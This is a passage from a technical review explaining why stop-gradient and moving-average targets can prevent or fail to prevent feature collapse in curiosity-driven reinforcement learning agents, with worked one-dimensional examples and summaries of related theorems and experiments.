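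Two other recent papers use the same kind of target for different purposes. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* includes Proto-RL, a 2021 exploration method, among its baselines, with an averaging rate of 0.95. Proto-RL uses the slow copy to train its features but rewards the agent for visiting a wide spread of states, so a drop in the prediction loss wouldn't directly remove the reward. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) includes a baseline agent that predicts a slow copy's features but learns from task rewards, with no curiosity reward. Neither paper tests whether a slow target would keep a prediction-error reward informative over a long run.

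## Why stop-gradient can prevent collapse, and when it fails

A stop-gradient can prevent collapse by changing the path that training takes. It doesn't make collapse a worse solution, because a constant encoder has zero forward loss with or without it. Instead, it removes the part of each encoder update that makes the target easier to predict. The effect of the rest of the update on the features depends mostly on how well the forward model keeps up with the encoder. This is a difficulty for curiosity, which sends the agent to the places where the forward model is behind.

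### The one-dimensional example with a stop-gradient

In the earlier example, the encoder maps an observation x to w x, and the next observation is x′ = x + a + e, where a is a random action and e is noise. Under the full gradient, w decayed exponentially. With a stop-gradient on the target, the gradient reaches w only through the forward model's input.

Let the forward model predict p · (w x) + q · a, where p and q are trainable. The best values are p = 1 and q = w, and the prediction then misses by −w e. With the target held constant, the derivative of the squared error with respect to w is

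2 · (−w e) · x

The noise is independent of x and averages to zero, so this product also averages to zero. If w starts at 1, it stays there apart from small random movements between batches. If the noise variance is 1, the average reward also stays at 1.

The same thing happens with any optimal linear forward model. Its errors are uncorrelated with its input, because any correlation could be used to improve its predictions. The encoder therefore can't reduce the loss by changing that input.

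This protection weakens when p is wrong. The average derivative becomes 2 p (p − 1) w times the average of x², so w shrinks if p is 1.1 and grows if p is 0.9. The shrinkage is slightly stronger than the growth. If p varies randomly around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, x has variance 1 and the step size is 0.05, then w shrinks by 0.1% per step on average. The predictable feature in the earlier two-feature table shrank at the same rate under the full gradient.

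A larger error can cause complete collapse. Suppose p starts at 2 and w at 1, and both learn at the same rate in very small steps. Then p falls towards 1, but w approaches zero while p is still about 1.73. If p learns nine times faster than w, it reaches 1 while w is still 0.82. A starting value of 2 is extreme, but the example shows that the stop-gradient isn't enough on its own to prevent collapse.

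### A quantity that training cannot change

Tang and colleagues proved a general version for many features. Their model has a finite number of states, a fixed policy and a table Φ, with one row per state and one column per feature. The row for state x is its feature vector φ(x). The forward model is a square matrix P that ignores the action, and y is the next state:

L = average of ‖ φ(x) P − φ(y) ‖²

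The theorem has two conditions. P must minimize L for the current Φ at every moment, and Φ must follow the gradient of L with φ(y) held constant, in infinitely small steps. Then

d/dt (ΦᵀΦ) = 0

Each diagonal entry of ΦᵀΦ is the sum of one feature's squared values over all states, and each off-diagonal entry measures the overlap between two features. If the matrix stays the same, no feature can shrink to zero, and two features that start out different can't become identical.

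The proof is short. Let A = ΦP be the table of predictions, and let G be the derivative of L with respect to A. P affects the loss only through A, so the derivative with respect to P is ΦᵀG. Since P is optimal, ΦᵀG = 0. With the target held constant, Φ also affects the loss only through A, so gradient descent changes Φ at the rate −GPᵀ. Multiplying this by Φᵀ gives

Φᵀ (dΦ/dt) = −ΦᵀG Pᵀ = 0

The rate of change of ΦᵀΦ is this product plus its transpose, so it is also zero. The equation ΦᵀG = 0 is the matrix form of the earlier point that an optimal model's errors are uncorrelated with its inputs. Without the stop-gradient, Φ would also affect the loss through φ(y), and choosing the optimal P would not cancel that effect.

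Tang and colleagues checked both conditions on 100 random decision processes with 20 states each. The encoder had two features, whose columns in Φ started at right angles. With a stop-gradient and an optimal forward model, the columns stayed close to right angles. They began to align when the full gradient replaced the stop-gradient or when random noise corrupted the forward model. The plot covers 500 updates, so it shows only the start of a collapse. It also measures only the angle between the columns, so it wouldn't reveal shrinking features.

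In further tests, larger step sizes and noisier forward models both made the columns align more. Any real agent trains with finite steps and an imperfect forward model, so its ΦᵀΦ will drift to some extent.

### What can still disappear

ΦᵀΦ doesn't subtract each feature's mean, so a large constant feature counts as much as one that varies. For example, in a two-state environment from the appendix by Tang and colleagues, the agent stays where it is with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Suppose the encoder has a single feature that starts at 1 in one state and 0 in the other. Under the theorem's dynamics, training moves both values to 0.71. The sum of squares is still 1, as the theorem requires, but the average forward loss has fallen from 0.095 to zero because the two states now have the same feature value.

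Tang and colleagues use this environment to study where training can stop. They don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their equations. With several features, one direction can become constant in this way while the others stay informative. Losing one direction would have little effect on a curious agent with hundreds of features.

A bigger concern is what the remaining directions represent. The paper's result on this requires three more assumptions: all states are equally common, the columns of Φ start at right angles to each other with length one, and every transition is as likely as its reverse. Under these assumptions, training moves the features towards the eigenvectors of the transition matrix with the largest absolute eigenvalues. An eigenvector assigns a number to each state so that the average number one step later is λ times the current one, where λ is the eigenvalue. λ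 is close to 1 for a number that identifies the agent's room, since the agent usually stays in the same room from one step to the next, and close to 0 for a number that describes randomly flickering leaves.

The third assumption fails whenever an event can't be undone, such as picking up a key that the agent can't put back. In simulations without this assumption, the features still captured more of the transition structure over time, but not always steadily. Training can also stall at less informative features.

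For a curious agent, the result has an unwelcome side. Under the same assumptions, the average forward loss for k such features is

(k − sum of their λ²) / number of states

The features with the largest λ² therefore give the lowest average reward possible for that fixed spread. This follows from the paper's formulas, although the paper doesn't discuss curiosity rewards. Similarly, the whitened encoder in the earlier example kept wall color and position but dropped the door. A stop-gradient can keep the features from vanishing while training gradually replaces the ones that produce reward with ones that don't.

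Preserving ΦᵀΦ is useful only if the initial encoder already gives different states clearly different features. If a deep random network initially maps all frames to nearly the same point, as described earlier for ReLU networks, almost all of ΦᵀΦ comes from the shared offset, so preserving it mostly preserves that offset. Checking the features' standard deviations and effective rank before the first update can reveal this problem.

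### Why curiosity strains the theorem

If the forward model were always optimal, the agent would earn a curiosity reward only for unpredictable noise, which curiosity shouldn't reward. To be useful, the reward needs a forward model that is still wrong about many transitions it could learn to predict, so that the agent is drawn to those transitions. The theorem therefore offers the least assurance when the reward is most useful. This is an inference from the theorem's conditions, as Tang and colleagues didn't study curious agents.

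The proof holds at each instant for whatever transitions the agent is collecting, provided that P is optimal for those transitions. A changing policy is a problem only because the forward model takes time to adapt to new transitions.

The earlier example with several rooms shows what the delay can do. There, the forward model predicts w x + b · a without noise, and every new room needs its own b, which starts at zero. The prediction error is (b − w) a, so with a stop-gradient the derivative with respect to w is 2 (b − w) times the average of a · x. If actions are random, that average is zero and w does not change. But a trained policy chooses actions based on what it observes. Suppose it tends to move back towards the middle of each room, so that a · x averages −0.5 while x² and a² both average 1. If the agent trains on one room at a time and never returns, each room then cuts w by a third.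 The full gradient would halve w in each room under either policy. The earlier figure of 0.09 after ten rooms was higher because it assumed the agent kept training on the old rooms too.

| Training method | Policy | w after ten rooms | Reward for a comparable surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | Either | 0.001 | 0.0001% |
| Stop-gradient | Random | 1.00 | 100% |
| Stop-gradient | Moves towards the middle | 0.017 | 0.03% |
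| Stop-gradient, forward model learns nine times faster | Moves towards the middle | 0.58 | 34% |

In the third row, the stop-gradient slows the shrinkage but falls far short of preventing it. A policy that tended to move outwards would make w grow instead. Real networks won't follow these numbers, but the example shows how a policy and a slow forward model can together undo much of the stop-gradient's protection.

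An experiment could measure the effect in a real agent by using a stop-gradient throughout and varying both the policy (curious or random) and the number of forward-model updates per encoder update (1, 4 or 16). At regular intervals, the experimenter would freeze the encoder and train a copy of the forward model until its loss stopped falling. The difference between the running model's loss and the copy's loss would measure how far the running model is from optimal. If the inference is right, this difference and the changes in feature spread should be larger for curious agents, and extra forward-model updates should reduce both. Training another group of agents on transitions recorded from a curious agent would test whether the data alone cause the damage.

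### Adding actions and partial observation

The forward model in a curiosity reward receives the action, but the 2023 theorem doesn't include actions. In *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024) give each action its own matrix and prove that ΦᵀΦ still doesn't change as long as every matrix is optimal.

Giving the forward model the agent's action changes which features survive. Suppose the agent presses a lamp's switch half of the time, which flips the lamp, and waits the other half, which leaves it unchanged. Without the action, the model can't predict whether the lamp will be on, so training favors other features. The lamp's eigenvalue is −1 for pressing and +1 for waiting. The average of the two is 0, but the average of their squares is 1, the highest possible value. Khetarpal and colleagues show that training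 with actions ranks features by the average of the squares, so the lamp would rank at the top.

This ranking assumes that the policy is uniformly random and that all actions share the same eigenvectors. The paper does report that features learned with actions were much more robust to changes in the data-collecting policy. But it tested this by perturbing that policy in small random environments, whereas a curious agent's policy keeps changing in response to the features.

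Ni and colleagues extend the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings. Their encoder is a linear map of the last few observations and actions, and their forward model is the sum of one term for the features and another for the action. If the forward model is always optimal, ΦᵀΦ again stays constant, where Φ is now the matrix of encoder weights. This holds for both a plain stop-gradient and a moving-average target. But because the two terms are added, an action shifts the predicted features by the same amount everywhere, so this forward model can't represent that "move forward" does nothing at a wall.

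The experiments used encoders with two features on Mountain Car, which is fully observable, and Load-Unload, which is only partly observable. Across 100 random seeds, the columns stayed several orders of magnitude closer to right angles with either kind of protection than with the full gradient.

The results were less clear-cut for larger agents. Ni and colleagues measured the matrix rank of 50 features over batches of 512 inputs on four simulated walking and running tasks. Under the full gradient, the rank fell sharply from its starting value of 50, and the agents earned less reward. A plain stop-gradient and a moving-average target both limited these effects.

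On 20 MiniGrid tasks, which are small grid worlds with sparse rewards and a limited view, only the moving-average target preserved the rank. Encoders trained with a plain stop-gradient lost rank, although less than those trained with the full gradient. The theorem treats both kinds of target alike, so it can't explain this difference. Rank also fell in agents trained without a forward loss, which suggests that sparse rewards were part of the cause. All these encoders also learned from the task reward, and none of the agents had a curiosity reward. But curiosity is usually used where rewards are sparse and observation is partial, so this is the most relevant evidence against relying on a plain stop-gradient.

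Another option is to make the forward model learn faster. Citing the theory above, Hauri and Zenke (2026) did this in *Dreamer-CDP*, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined experience. They use a stop-gradient with no moving average and give the networks that predict the next features a higher learning rate. On Crafter, their agent scored 16.2%, compared with 14.5% for the version that reconstructs images and 3.2% for a version with neither the feature-prediction loss nor the reconstruction loss. When they blocked the gradient from reward prediction, the score fell only to 12.7%, so reward learning wasn't the only thing keeping the features useful. Their main tests remove loss terms but don't vary the learning rates, so it isn't clear how much the faster forward model contributed.

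Research outside reinforcement learning also suggests that whether a stop-gradient prevents collapse depends on the rest of the training setup. In the classification model by Yao and colleagues, where contradictory samples pulled all the labels together, adding a stop-gradient along with the trainable map kept the classes apart. But *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (2025) reports a collapse when training used an incomplete version of its objective, despite the alternating updates that a stop-gradient makes possible.

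### What a moving average adds, and how it can hurt

In the one-dimensional example, let the target be u x′, where u is a slow copy of w. The best forward model predicts u x + u a, with error −u e, so the average gradient on w is again zero and u drifts towards w. With an optimal forward model, the slow copy therefore adds no further protection against shrinkage.

A moving-average target probably helps by giving an imperfect forward model more time to adapt to changes in the encoder. If the encoder changes suddenly, a copy that moves 1% of the way toward it per update spreads the change over a few hundred updates. This may be why the moving average helped on MiniGrid, though Ni and colleagues didn't test the explanation. In the small simulations by Tang and colleagues, where the forward model was always optimal, moving-average targets behaved much like a plain stop-gradient. The features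 improved much less with a completely frozen target.

The averaging can also cause trouble early in training. *Understanding Early Collapse in Predictive World-Model Pretraining*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, describes a phase in which the prediction loss drops quickly while the features remain useless for other tasks. It attributes this to a target that stays too close to the encoder, which makes prediction trivial. The phase lasted thousands of steps on both images and sensor data. According to the paper's analysis, the phase ends once the encoder's updates outpace the averaging, and the risk also depends on which parts of the input the model must predict.

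Those models learn from fixed datasets, so a temporary collapse only delays their training. A curious agent collects its own data, and during a collapse its policy would train on a reward that carries almost no information but that normalization scales back up. BYOL-Explore did well despite this risk, though its published results can't show whether it temporarily collapsed.

In *Leveraging Self-Supervised Learning for Fraud Detection in Tabular Data*, De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues analyse a linear model whose target weights are always a fixed fraction τ of the encoder's weights. An encoder with all its weights at zero is stable when τ is below a critical value, so small weights shrink back to zero, but they grow when τ is above it. The same happens in the one-dimensional example with a target of τ w x′. If p is positive, w shrinks when τ is smaller than p and grows when τ is larger.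 The weights of a real moving average don't stay at a fixed ratio to the encoder's, so the critical value can't be used directly as a setting.

Akbulut's self-published 2026 draft describes a collapse that did not correct itself. Small models trained to predict changes in computer code stopped improving after about 700 steps because the moving average followed the encoder too quickly. The cosine between the target features of consecutive states climbed to about 0.999 well before the loss curves looked wrong, and a curious agent could log the same number with little extra compute. Training was stable for 15,000 steps when the moving average moved only 0.001% of the way towards the encoder at each update, or when it was frozen at random weights. However, the draft mainly measures success by how well predictions match the target, which doesn't show that the features are useful. Frozen random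 targets also did badly in BYOL-Explore.

A better frozen target may avoid both problems. *Rethinking JEPA* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first trains a target encoder to reconstruct the hidden parts of videos, then freezes it while a second encoder learns to predict its features. The paper reports that this is enough for video, and that moving averages make it harder to choose between models and tie the designs of the two encoders together. But training any encoder in advance would require recordings of places the curious agent hasn't explored yet.
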